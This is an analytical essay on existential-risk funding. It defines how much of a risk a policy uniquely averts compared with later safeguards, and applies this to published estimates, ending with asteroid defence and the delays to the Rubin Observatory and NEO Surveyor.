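# Counterfactual uniqueness in existential-risk funding: how much risk a policy averts that nothing later would have averted

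## The difference between addressing a risk and uniquely addressing it

An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of some other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in similar words in 2002, and *Existential Risk* repeats his definition. Philosophers still dispute the exact definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys several definitions, some based on lost expected value and others on lost potential, and thinks the concept is not completely clear. Permanence is the part that matters most to a funder, because nobody can repair such a catastrophe afterwards, so any work that reduces the risk has to come before it.

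*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) lists nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence and biotechnology among the areas of concern, and pandemic preparedness and the regulation of dangerous technologies among the possible responses. It gives 10^16 future lives as a typical lower-end estimate of what is at stake. With stakes that large, almost any reduction in risk looks worth funding. The stakes are the same whichever grant averts the catastrophe, so the choice between two grants depends on how much each lowers the risk.

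A policy can address a risk without uniquely addressing all of it. Suppose a government stockpiles a drug against an engineered pathogen, and ten years later a cheap vaccine makes the pathogen harmless. If we credit the stockpile with a century of safety, we are measuring the risk it addresses. To measure the risk it uniquely addresses, we have to compare it with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the stockpile. The vaccine would still have arrived, so the stockpile uniquely addresses only the risk during the first ten years.

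The two measures can rank grants in opposite orders. Suppose the stockpile would cut the risk by 4.6 percentage points over a century if no vaccine ever came, while a treaty of the same cost would cut it by 1 point that nothing else would ever avert. The stockpile addresses more than four times as much risk as the treaty. But if the vaccine would have averted nine-tenths of the stockpile's 4.6 points anyway, the stockpile uniquely addresses only 0.46 points, about half as much as the treaty.

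### Four worlds

Call any policy, institution or technology that would arrive after the funded policy, and avert some of the same risk, a later safeguard. The policy may or may not exist, and later safeguards may or may not exist, which makes four possible worlds. Each has its own chance of catastrophe over some stated period. Write that chance as R. Then:

G = R(no policy, no later safeguards) − R(policy, no later safeguards)

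U = R(no policy, later safeguards) − R(policy, later safeguards)

D = 1 − U/G

The overall risk reduction, G, is how much the policy would lower risk if no later safeguard arrived. The unique risk reduction, U, is how much it lowers risk given the safeguards that would in fact arrive. Both are in percentage points (pp), so a fall from 3% to 2% is 1 pp. Displacement, D, is the fraction of the overall reduction that would have happened anyway. The unique share is the remaining fraction, U/G, which equals 1 − D.

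It follows that U = G × (1 − D). This is true by definition. If a funder could get D only by estimating U and dividing it by G, the formula would just return that estimate of U. It is useful only when a funder can learn about G and D separately, for example from engineers who know how well a stockpile works and vaccine developers who know how far off a vaccine is.

We can't observe either quantity directly, because only one of the four worlds ever happens. Randomized trials in medicine get around this problem by treating some patients and not others. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* rules that out here, since nobody can start several worlds and try a different strategy in each. G and U are therefore always estimates. G is the stranger of the two, because it compares two worlds that have no later safeguards and will probably never exist. The reason to estimate it on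 the way to U is that a world without later safeguards is simpler to model.

### A worked example

In this example, which covers 100 years, a hazard has a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in each year that humanity survives. A policy starts now and halves that chance to 0.05% a year. In year 10, a safeguard ends the hazard altogether, whether or not anyone funded the policy.

With no policy and no safeguard, the chance of getting through the century is 0.999^100, or 90.48%, so the risk is 9.52%. With the policy alone, the yearly chance rises to 0.9995 and the risk over the century falls to 4.88%. If the safeguard arrives in year 10, only the first ten years of exposure count, with or without the policy.

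| | Without the policy | With the policy | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later safeguard | 9.52% | 4.88% | G = 4.64 pp |
| Safeguard in year 10 | 1.00% | 0.50% | U = 0.50 pp |

The unique share is 0.50/4.64, or about 11%, and displacement is about 89%. The policy halves the risk in both rows, but there is far less risk to halve in the lower row.

The unique share depends heavily on the period. Over the first 10 years, all the risk the policy averts is uniquely averted, because the safeguard does not exist yet, so G equals U. Over 1,000 years, G rises to about 23.9 pp while U stays at 0.50 pp, so the unique share drops to 2%. It drops because the longer period adds centuries in which the policy would have kept averting risk if the safeguard had never come. A funder who takes G from one study and D from another has to check that both cover the same period, because otherwise their product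 is meaningless.

That early stretch of unique work is the usual reason for favouring near-term risks. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, makes the point that only people alive now can act now, whereas others can deal with future risks later. It also lists opposing considerations: later risks might be larger, and building capacity now might increase the total effort that goes into them.

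The example assumes that the safeguard arrives in year 10 regardless, but a policy that builds capacity may change which safeguards come later, so U has to be calculated with the safeguards that would exist in each world. Suppose that funding the policy makes everyone else relax, so that the safeguard arrives in year 20 instead. The world then faces 20 years at 0.05% with the policy or 10 years at 0.1% without it, and U is almost exactly zero. If the safeguard is delayed any further, the policy does net harm and D is above 100%. If instead the safeguard could only ever grow out of the policy, the risk is the full 9.52% without the policy and 0.50% with it. U is then about 9.0 pp, nearly twice G, and D is roughly −94%. "Fraction that would have happened anyway" is a good description of D only where the policy has little effect on later safeguards.

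### What other writers call it

The phrases "uniquely addresses", "uniquely reduces" and "counterfactual uniqueness" have no settled meaning in writing on existential-risk funding. Funders do share the concern behind them, but usually call it counterfactual impact. Founders Pledge, a grant-maker that works on catastrophic risks, lists it first among the factors it considers in potential grants.

At least one group has built this idea into a model. The Effective Institutions Project looks for ways to improve decision-making in powerful institutions, and its *A landscape analysis of institutional improvement* covers 41 of them. The model estimates how much a large philanthropic investment in each might reduce existential risk over 100 years, allowing for how feasible it is to influence the institution and how likely it is that equivalent improvements would happen in that time anyway. This is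 effectively G × (1 − D). In the model, good efforts across all 41 might remove up to about 1.2 pp of an assumed 8% risk, though the Effective Institutions Project asked readers not to take its numbers literally. The method also leaves out when an equivalent improvement would happen, and one in year 5 would displace far more of the protection than one in year 95.

*How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) examines proposals to build well-stocked shelters whose occupants could restart civilization. Beckstead reasons that a refuge would help only if a global catastrophe occurred, the people inside survived it, and they could then help civilization recover when the people outside could not. The last condition is hard to meet because much of the world already works as a refuge by accident. Switzerland has bunkers for its whole population, nuclear submarines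 can stay under water for more than 90 days with crews of over 100, and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern infrastructure. Beckstead concludes that purpose-built refuges would add little to the world's stock of people, food or skills, though they might add something unique in isolation and coordination.

That is close to the question here, but it concerns a different quantity. The bunkers and submarines already exist, so they are present in all four worlds and make G small. Displacement would come from refuges that somebody else was going to build later.

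Neglectedness, a standard test in this field, differs from the unique share in the same way. It measures how much work people are already doing on a problem. Greaves and Tarsney use it when discussing broad aims, such as better education, that might reduce existential risk indirectly. They argue that governments and philanthropists already give many of these aims so much attention that one more funder may struggle to make progress. This too is a reason to expect a small G. A risk that nobody funds today can still have a low unique share if it will attract a lot of money as soon as the danger becomes obvious.

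### Contingency

The nearest established idea comes from MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, a technical note that formalises a way of judging the long-run importance of events. They take some feature of the world, which could be anything from a headache to the existence of civilization, and some event that affects how long the feature lasts. Let T be the feature's duration given the event and V the total value it contributes, and let ΔT and ΔV be the changes the event makes to them. Then:

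Significance = ΔV/ΔT

Persistence = T

Contingency = ΔT/T

Multiplying significance, persistence and contingency gives ΔV, the value an event adds. Contingency is 1 when a state of affairs would never have existed without the event, and 0 when the event makes no difference to how long it lasts. *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency* relays the informal version from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*: if the event had not occurred, would the state of affairs have come about eventually anyway?

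In the worked example, let the feature be "this hazard stands at half its old level or lower". With the policy, this holds for all 100 years. Without the policy, it holds for only 90 years, starting when the safeguard takes effect in year 10. So ΔT is 10, T is 100, and contingency is 10%, compared with a unique share of just under 11%. The two differ slightly because contingency counts every year equally, while G gives a little less weight to later years, since the catastrophe may already have happened by then.

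Contingency matches the unique share this closely only because the hazard is constant. If nearly all the danger fell in the first decade, contingency would still be 10%, but the unique share would be close to 100%. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which an event's share of a feature's duration differs from its share of the value. The feature is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. It would have been present in the middle two anyway, and the event adds the first and last. Half of the duration is due to the event, so contingency is 1/2, but the event accounts for 9 of the 15 units of value, or 60%. They sketch an alternative definition, ΔV/V, which would give 60%. This is the better model for the unique share, which is a ratio of risks, not years, but they warn that contingency in this sense is harder to estimate.

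MacAskill and colleagues' treatment of uncertainty also applies here. A funder rarely knows G or D and has to average over possibilities, but the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, the risk is large and obvious, with G at 8 pp, but others would soon act, so D is 95% and U is 0.4 pp. In the other, the risk is small and obscure, with G at 1 pp, D at 50% and U at 0.5 pp. The expected U is 0.45 pp. Multiplying the average G of 4.5 pp by one minus the average D of 72.5% gives 1.24 pp, nearly three times too much. This method overstates the policy's value whenever big risks are also the ones that others would deal with, which seems fairly common. MacAskill and colleagues avoid the error by defining contingency under uncertainty as a ratio of expected values. Similarly, the formula here holds exactly if D is defined as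 1 minus expected U over expected G, which is 90% in this example. An uncertain arrival date for the safeguard needs the same care, and the formulas for it will be given in the discussion of asteroid defence.

### Averted anyway, or lost anyway

Someone who says a grant "would have made no difference in the end" may mean that somebody or something else would have averted the catastrophe without it, so humanity would have been safe either way. Or they may mean that a different catastrophe would have destroyed humanity later, with or without the grant.

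Only the objection that the catastrophe would have been averted anyway bears on U. The other objection concerns what the philosopher Christian Tarsney calls "exogenous nullifying events". Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of Tarsney's paper on the epistemic challenge to longtermism describes these as later events after which the state of the world no longer depends on what the original intervention achieved. For an intervention meant to keep civilization in existence, the negative kind are further existential catastrophes, such as a self-destructive war or a lethal pathogen. The intervention stops accruing value when one strikes, but it has still extended civilization's existence by the time in between, which might be a decade or a million years.

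A later catastrophe of another kind therefore lowers the value of each percentage point of U, by an amount that depends on what happens to the people saved, but doesn't change U itself. Keeping U separate from the value of each point also helps funders avoid counting other dangers twice, once by lowering U because "something else will probably get us" and again by valuing survival with a forecast that already includes those dangers.

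## Estimating the overall risk reduction

A funder can estimate G from four numbers: the baseline risk, the share of that risk the policy could reach, the chance that the policy goes ahead, and the fraction of the reachable risk that the policy would remove if it went ahead.

Take a network that tests sewage for new pathogens. Suppose that engineered pandemics would carry a 4% existential risk over a century if no later safeguard ever arrived, and that half of this risk comes from outbreaks the network could catch early. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that a government builds the network and keeps it running, and that early warning would prevent 30% of the catastrophes within its reach. Then:

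G = 4% × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.36 pp

The 60% is the chance of getting the network given the funding. Another government might build the same thing five years later without the funder's help, but that possibility belongs in D, and lowering the 60% as well would count it twice. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four numbers is 1.5 times too high, G comes out about five times too high.

The baseline is usually the only one of the four with published figures, and those are rough. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that even after a lot of research, it may still be appropriate to be uncertain about orders of magnitude, although there is at least some relevant evidence for asteroid impacts. The uncertainty can also be lopsided, since an estimate of 10% could be a hundred times too high but can't be a hundred times too low.

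### A package for the US government

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if it cares only about people alive today. The paper defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

Shulman and Thornley take their baseline from the philosopher Toby Ord, mostly from his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord puts the existential risk over a century at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the same period at 5%. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one is about 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is 1 − 0.83^(1/10), or about 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley admit that this decade may be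 safer than later ones, because the worst period for AI and pandemics could be more than ten years off. They add that the world will probably be better prepared by then.

The package would run for ten years. These are the costs they list:

| Item | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity measures from the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176.4 billion |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
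| A bigger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

The total is $319.6 billion, and they use $400 billion to be safe. They expect the package to cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and they consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate. These are relative cuts of about 5% and 27% from a baseline risk of 1.85%.

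They ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours in 2025, which differ in whatever we are uncertain about. If there is a 55% chance that the next president will be a Democrat, then a Democrat wins in 55% of the worlds. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, and they call this a low bar. They don't work out the reachable share and the effect for each item. The thought experiment makes the claim easier to judge, but it adds no evidence for it.

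Read literally, the 1 in 1,000 estimate measures U over one decade, not G. The imagined worlds contain whatever safeguards our own world is likely to get, including any that arrive partway through the decade. In a world where a new vaccine would have stopped the pandemic anyway, the package doesn't prevent a catastrophe, so that world doesn't count towards the 1 in 1,000. To get G, we would have to remove the later safeguards from every world and count again. It is easy to estimate G by accident, by counting every world in which the package stops a pathogen without asking whether something else would have stopped it.

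G and U should be close over one decade, but the gap grows with the period, as in the earlier worked example. If the package kept cutting the risk by 0.1 pp every decade, G over the century would be nearly 1 pp, but U might still be little more than 0.1 pp if others would have built similar defences by 2035.

A funder concerned with existential risk also has to convert the figures into estimates of existential risk, since humanity could recover from many catastrophes that kill 5 billion people. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1% over the century. If we use that instead of the 5%, the same arithmetic gives a baseline of about 1.36% per decade, and the part of the 0.1 pp that comes from preventing nuclear war shrinks much further.

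### Whether the average hides weak spending

Shulman and Thornley put a dollar value on the 0.1 pp risk reduction by estimating how many American lives it would save. It lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 pp, because a global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a world population of less than 9 billion. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount it at 7% a year, as if all of it came at the end of the decade. This leaves $646 billion, compared with a cost of $400 billion. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

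A package can pass this test even if most of its spending would fail on its own. About 94% of the listed spending goes to biological risks, although AI is the largest of the three risks in Ord's figures. Suppose the AI and nuclear work, at $20 billion, accounts for 0.08 pp of the 0.1 pp, and the remaining $380 billion accounts for 0.02 pp. The first part is then worth about $517 billion, far more than it costs. The second is worth about $129 billion, a third of what it costs, so a government that assessed each part separately would not fund it.

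Shulman and Thornley can reply that their main calculation is deliberately conservative. With a cut of 0.5 pp, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the package is worth about $8 trillion, more than 20 times its cost. If the split stays the same, the weak part is then worth $1.6 trillion, well above its cost. But this reply depends on the 0.5 pp cut, which is their judgement. If the cut is 0.1 pp, the weak part is worth only $322 billion even with the more favourable value per life and discount rate, which is still below its cost.

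They also defend the pandemic measures on separate grounds. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. This is a good argument for a government, but it doesn't help a funder who wants to know how much existential risk the last billion dollars would remove.

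Returns also fall because each project leaves less risk for the next one to remove, as Shulman and Thornley illustrate. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the existential risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and the observatory would halve the second. Either one alone removes 0.5 pp, but whichever comes second removes only 0.25 pp. A project's G therefore depends on what is already in place when it starts.

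### Two models of what money buys

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, writes the effect of spending as an equation. If society spends x, the risk is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no mitigation, φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes that fraction. In his baseline case, δ₀ is a one-time 1% risk that AI causes extinction, φ is one half, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Spending that much therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

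Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would bring the risk down to 0.67%. He then ran 10 million simulations in which these inputs varied widely. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the runs, because the risk was small or the spending reduced it too little.

These shares of GDP are hard to reconcile with Jones's own inputs. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, and he values a life at about $10 million. If spending the $85,000 lowers a person's risk of death by 0.25 pp, the reduction is worth $25,000 to that person. The spending therefore costs more than three times what it is worth, yet the model recommends spending more than a year and a half's GDP over the decade. The mismatch seems to arise because Jones's equation for the best share compares the effect of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's.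 This problem does not bear on whether his assumption about effectiveness, which is what matters for G, is right.

Some economic models leave out effectiveness. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even using the lowest risk estimates among AI experts. But they assume that paying guarantees a good outcome. Their result measures how much safety is worth, so a funder can't use it to estimate G.

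Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, compared twelve scenarios for a $100 million project. Each scenario specifies the chance that the project has any effect on existential risk (20% or 90%), the chance that the effect is good (55% or 90%), how much harm the project does if it backfires, and how much risk it removes per $1 billion if it succeeds. In the nine scenarios that Rethink Priorities did not label implausible, the expected risk reduction ranges from 0.2 to 7.2 basis points (1 basis point is 0.01 pp) per $1 billion.

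The expected reduction depends heavily on the chance of backfiring. Two of the scenarios differ only in the chance of a good effect, and raising it from 55% to 90% doubles the expected reduction from 0.8 to 1.6 basis points. The four-number calculation at the start of this section has no separate term for harm, so a funder who uses it should make the last number an average that includes negative values.

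Rethink Priorities counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years and compared the project with buying malaria nets. A risk reduction of about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion was enough to make the project ten times as cost-effective as the nets.

We can put all three estimates in the same unit by dividing the fall in risk by the money. For Jones, we use a US GDP of $30 trillion, which he implies in slides from August 2025 by equating a third of 1% of GDP with $100 billion.

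| | Risk and period | Assumed effect of spending | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley | Global catastrophe, one decade | $400 billion removes at least 0.1 pp, more likely 0.5 pp | 0.025 to 0.125 |
| Jones | Extinction by AI, about a decade | A year's GDP removes 0.25 pp | about 0.001 |
| Rethink Priorities | Existential catastrophe, 120 to 180 years | Set separately in each scenario | 0.2 to 7.2 |

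The highest figure is thousands of times the lowest. Some of this gap is expected, because a donor with $100 million can pick the best project available, whereas a government spending a large share of GDP would soon run out of good ones, and because Rethink Priorities covers a much longer period. But none of the three measured the effect of spending. Jones chose round numbers and tested a wide range around them, Shulman and Thornley gave their own judgement, and Rethink Priorities drew on what earlier researchers had thought plausible. For now, a funder should treat the effect of the policy as at least as uncertain as the baseline, and should prefer an estimate for a specific project to a general rate per dollar.

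The Rethink Priorities figures also measure something closer to U. Their first input is the chance that a project has a *counterfactual* effect, and a project that later safeguards would fully replace has no such effect. Treating these figures as G and then subtracting displacement would therefore subtract it twice.

### Counting the response twice

The same mistake is easier to make and harder to spot with a baseline. In *The Precipice*, Ord explains that his risk estimates already allow for the substantial efforts people will probably make as the risks grow, and that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compares humanity's position to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects us to remove before pulling the trigger. In this analogy, those efforts cut the total risk from about one in three to one in six.

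Suppose the response halves the risk from engineered pandemics too. Ord's 3% is then the risk that remains after the response, and the risk without it would be 6%. Now suppose a policy would remove a tenth of whatever risk there is.

| Starting point | Baseline | A tenth of it | Displacement subtracted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 6% | 0.60 pp | 50% | 0.30 pp |
| Response included | 3% | 0.30 pp | none | 0.30 pp |
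| Response included, then subtracted again | 3% | 0.30 pp | 50% | 0.15 pp |

The first two rows are both correct. In the first, 0.60 pp is G, and subtracting displacement gives U. In the second, the tenth of the baseline is already U. In the third, the funder mistakes 0.30 pp for G, subtracts displacement a second time, and ends up with half the true answer. In general, this mistake gives G × (1 − D)² instead of G × (1 − D), so the underestimate is proportionally larger when displacement is higher. If D is 90%, the funder undervalues the policy tenfold.

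The opposite mistake is to start from 6% and forget displacement, which overstates U by a factor of two here.

The second row is correct only if the policy removes the same fraction of the risk with and without the response, which it often won't. If later vaccines stop the same pathogens that a drug stockpile would have treated, the remaining 3% consists mostly of pathogens that neither can stop. The stockpile might then remove 1% of the remaining risk, and U would be 0.03 pp. A funder whose baseline includes the response therefore has to re-estimate the reachable share for the remaining risk.

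A forecast of society's response may include the policy itself. If a forecaster estimated the risk at 3% while assuming a 50% chance of a policy that removes 40% of the risk, the estimate already includes an expected reduction of 20%. The baseline without the policy is therefore 3% ÷ 0.8, or 3.75%.

### Telling the two kinds of baseline apart

The wording of a risk estimate is the best clue to whether it already accounts for future safety work. Jones defines δ₀ as the risk "with zero mitigation effort", which excludes any response. But he supports his choice of 1% partly by citing a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the question. When people are asked how likely a catastrophe is, they normally try to predict what will happen, including the effects of safety work. A survey answer is therefore probably too low to use as δ₀ in Jones's equation.

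Forecasting platforms are a clearer case, because they score people on what happens. Shulman and Thornley cite a Metaculus forecast of a 7.6% chance that, by 2100, an engineered pathogen will kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. That figure already accounts for the vaccines and treaties the forecasters expected. A frequency from the historical record reflects past safeguards but not future ones. Estimates from physical models, such as how often large asteroids strike, usually leave out any human response.

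It also matters why an estimate changes. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a later talk, Ord gives two reasons why the existential risk from climate change looks lower than it did when he wrote the book. Emissions are heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered, partly because people acted. Scientists also narrowed the likely range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely. The narrower range means the danger was smaller all along, so it lowers the baseline with or without a response, which lowers G. A fall in emissions that would have happened without the funded policy does not change G but raises D.

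Some baselines fall between the two kinds. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between developing stronger models, safety research and customers. The baseline gives safety a fixed 5%. Moving more computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Gan presents these as scenarios, not forecasts. Because the 5% is explicit, a funder can see how much safety work the baseline already includes, and that only efforts beyond that amount could still count as displacement.

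If a forecast doesn't make clear whether it accounts for future efforts to reduce the risk, the funder can ask the forecaster for both the risk they expect and the risk if nobody did more about it than they do today.

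## Estimating what later safeguards would have averted, with asteroid defence as the example

To estimate displacement, a funder has to forecast when later safeguards will arrive and how much of the hazard they will cover. Asteroid defence is a good test case because astronomers count the asteroids they have found and can estimate how many are left. Open Philanthropy (2013), a grant-maker that once considered funding the field, called the risk "extremely quantifiable" compared with risks such as nuclear war. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids at only about 1 in 1,000,000 per century, but the example is still useful because a method for estimating displacement that fails on asteroids will probably do worse on hazards that nobody can count.

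### The window formula

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, follows Bostrom in separating two kinds of risk. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. For example, the cumulative chance of an asteroid strike grows the longer we live on an undefended planet. A transition risk, which McAleese also calls a step risk, is a spike in risk that humanity faces once, during a particular change such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI.

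Take a state risk that is small and the same every year. Call the yearly risk r, and suppose that the funded policy removes a fraction f of it. If no later safeguard ever arrives, then over a horizon of H years:

G ≈ f × r × H

Now suppose that a later safeguard arrives after W years and removes a fraction c of the risk that the policy would have removed. W is the window. During the window the policy averts f × r each year that nothing else would have averted. After it, only the part that the safeguard misses is unique to the policy, so:

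U ≈ f × r × [W + (1 − c)(H − W)]

Dividing U by G gives the unique share:

U/G ≈ [W + (1 − c)(H − W)]/H

Both f and r cancel, so a funder can estimate the unique share without knowing how big the risk is or how well the policy works. The approximation holds while the total risk over the horizon stays small. In the earlier 100-year example, where the risk reached almost 10%, the formula gives 10% and the exact answer is just under 11%.

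| Window W | Coverage c | Unique share over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100% | 10% |
| 10 years | 80% | 28% |
| 20 years | 80% | 36% |
| 10 years | 50% | 55% |

With a window of 10 years and coverage of 80%, the unique share is 28%. Only 10 points of that come from the window, and the other 18 come from the fifth of the risk that the safeguard never covers, which the policy keeps averting for the remaining 90 years. Coverage matters even more over longer horizons, and over a very long one the unique share approaches 1 − c. Yet people who say "somebody will fix this soon anyway" are usually thinking about when the safeguard will arrive rather than how much of the risk it will cover.

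When the arrival date is uncertain, W should be the expected window, counting the whole horizon if the safeguard doesn't arrive within it. Suppose the horizon is 100 years and the safeguard would cover everything, with a 90% chance of arriving in year 10 and a 10% chance of never arriving. The expected window is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100, or 19 years, so the unique share is 19%, rather than the 10% given by using the most likely date. A project manager's most likely date will usually be too early to use as W, because projects slip by years far more often than they finish years ahead.

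Many safeguards arrive gradually. The unique share is then the fraction of risk the safeguard leaves uncovered, averaged over the years in the horizon. If coverage climbs steadily from nothing to 80% over 20 years and then stays there, the average is 28%, the same as if the full 80% had arrived at once in year 10.

In the formula, coverage means the share of the policy's risk reduction that the safeguard would also achieve. This is easy to confuse with the share of the whole hazard that the safeguard removes, and the two can differ a lot. A safeguard that removes 95% of a hazard has zero coverage if the policy addresses only the other 5%.

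### Protection that comes sooner, and risks faced once

Some policies only bring forward protection that was coming anyway. Such a policy averts only the risk in the years before the protection would otherwise have arrived.

In a 2012 forecast that Open Philanthropy cites, the planetary scientist Alan Harris estimated the average toll from asteroids at 64 deaths a year, nearly all of it from the small chance of a huge disaster. He expected further surveys to lower the toll to 33 by about 2030. A grant that completed those surveys two years early would save 62 lives in expectation (2 × 31). A funder who credited the grant with a century of the lower toll would count 3,100 lives. The unique share is 2%, even if the old telescopes would have taken 18 years to finish the surveys, because the grant changes only the last two of those years.

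For a transition risk, the unique share depends on whether the later safeguard is ready when the change comes. A safeguard that arrives even a month late averts none of the risk. The lengths of the horizon and the window don't matter in themselves. If the safeguard has a chance p of being ready in time and would then avert a fraction c of the risk, the policy's unique share is 1 − p × c. When the safeguard would give complete protection, this is simply the chance that it is not ready in time.

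An asteroid can also pose a risk on a single date, once astronomers have found it and worked out when it might arrive. In early 2025 they gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 3.2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further observations ruled that out. A rocket that was already ready would have been uniquely useful only if nobody could have built another in time. If there had been a 70% chance of building another in time, 30% of the risk averted by the first rocket would have been unique to it.

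That calculation assumes that the size of the risk does not depend on whether the safeguard is ready. Suppose instead that a transition is equally likely to come early, with a 4% risk and no safeguard, or late, with a 1% risk and a complete safeguard. The chance that the safeguard is not ready is 50%, but the unique share is 80%, because that much of the risk lies in the early case. The unique share seems likely to exceed the chance that the safeguard is not ready whenever rushing a transition makes it more dangerous.

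### Tan's estimate for a standby rocket

Joel Tan wrote *Shallow Report on Asteroids* (2022) for CEARCH, a group that searches for cost-effective causes. The report quantifies displacement, which few cost-effectiveness estimates in this field do. Tan considers lobbying the US government to keep a rocket on standby that could destroy or deflect an asteroid. The rocket would be for asteroids that astronomers spot too late to build a mission to order, which takes about five years of preparation.

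Tan gives the lobbying a 54% chance of success. He gives ATLAS, a network of telescopes that looks for asteroids on their final approach, a 59% chance of seeing the object, and the rocket a 98% chance of stopping it. Multiplying these probabilities gives a reduction of about 32% in the remaining asteroid risk.

To value that remaining risk, he starts from the harm that asteroids would cause in an average year if nobody did anything. He assumes that protection would avert this much harm every year, then applies five discounts, which belong in different parts of the calculation.

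| Tan's discount | Size | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that existing surveys already prevent | 38.71%, once | G |
| Future progress led by NASA | 12.92% a year | D |
| Budget cuts that disable NASA's planetary defence office | 0.41% a year | G |
| Nuclear war that kills everyone first | 0.07% a year | The value of each life saved |
| Unknown factors, including action by others | 0.1% a year | Partly D |

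The four yearly discounts combine to 13.4%, so benefits that continue forever are worth only as much as 7.4 years of them. Taking off the 38.71% leaves about 4.6 years. Tan's totals match this. He expects an asteroid more than 10 km across to kill 6.3 billion people, and he counts each death as 29.3 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a measure of healthy life lost, which gives 185 billion DALYs. His figure for the permanent benefit is 842 billion DALYs, or 4.6 times as much.

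Without the discounts for existing surveys and future progress, the yearly discount would be about 0.58%, and permanent protection would be worth roughly 170 years of full benefit. These two discounts therefore remove more than 97% of the value.

Only the second is displacement. Astronomers had already found the objects behind the 38.71% when Tan wrote, so those discoveries exist in all four worlds and make G smaller, just as Switzerland's bunkers do for refuges. This reduces the 170 years to about 106. Future progress then reduces the 106 to 4.6, leaving a unique share of 4.3%.

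Tan's conclusion depends heavily on the 12.92% discount. With it, he finds that the lobbying would avert 1,352 DALYs per $100,000, about twice as many as a top charity recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Without it, the lobbying would look about 46 times as good as that charity.

He derives the 12.92% from discovery rates. About 25,000 near-Earth objects are more than 140 metres across, and he takes these to pose 99% of the risk. Existing surveys were finding about 500 a year, or 2% of them. He calculates from a 2007 NASA study that the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile would add 6.2% a year, and NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, another 6.7%. He then lowers the total somewhat, because neither telescope was working yet and a deflection mission might fail.

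These are percentages of *all* the objects, but Tan applies them each year to what remains, so the remainder never reaches zero. If the surveys instead removed 12.92% of the original risk every year, they would finish in under five years, and permanent protection would be worth less than two years of full benefit. That timeline is closer to his forecast, elsewhere in the report, that astronomers would probably find all the objects over 140 metres by 2028. Adding the two telescopes' rates also assumes that they would never find the same asteroid.

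### What the surveys have done since

| | NASA's 2007 study | Tan in October 2022 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin begins its survey | 2014 | 2024 | Began in June 2026 |
| Infrared space telescope | 2013 | 2026 | Launch in September 2027 at the earliest |

The Rubin Observatory began its ten-year survey at the end of June 2026, according to UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026). Tan had expected it to start in about two years, but it took nearly four. NEO Surveyor is further behind. JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date, and in late October NASA (2026) was still preparing the spacecraft's sunshade. The Washington Times (2026) reports that NASA's inspector general blamed a funding shortage for a delay to 2028, and that the cost had risen from $1 billion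 to $1.6 billion.

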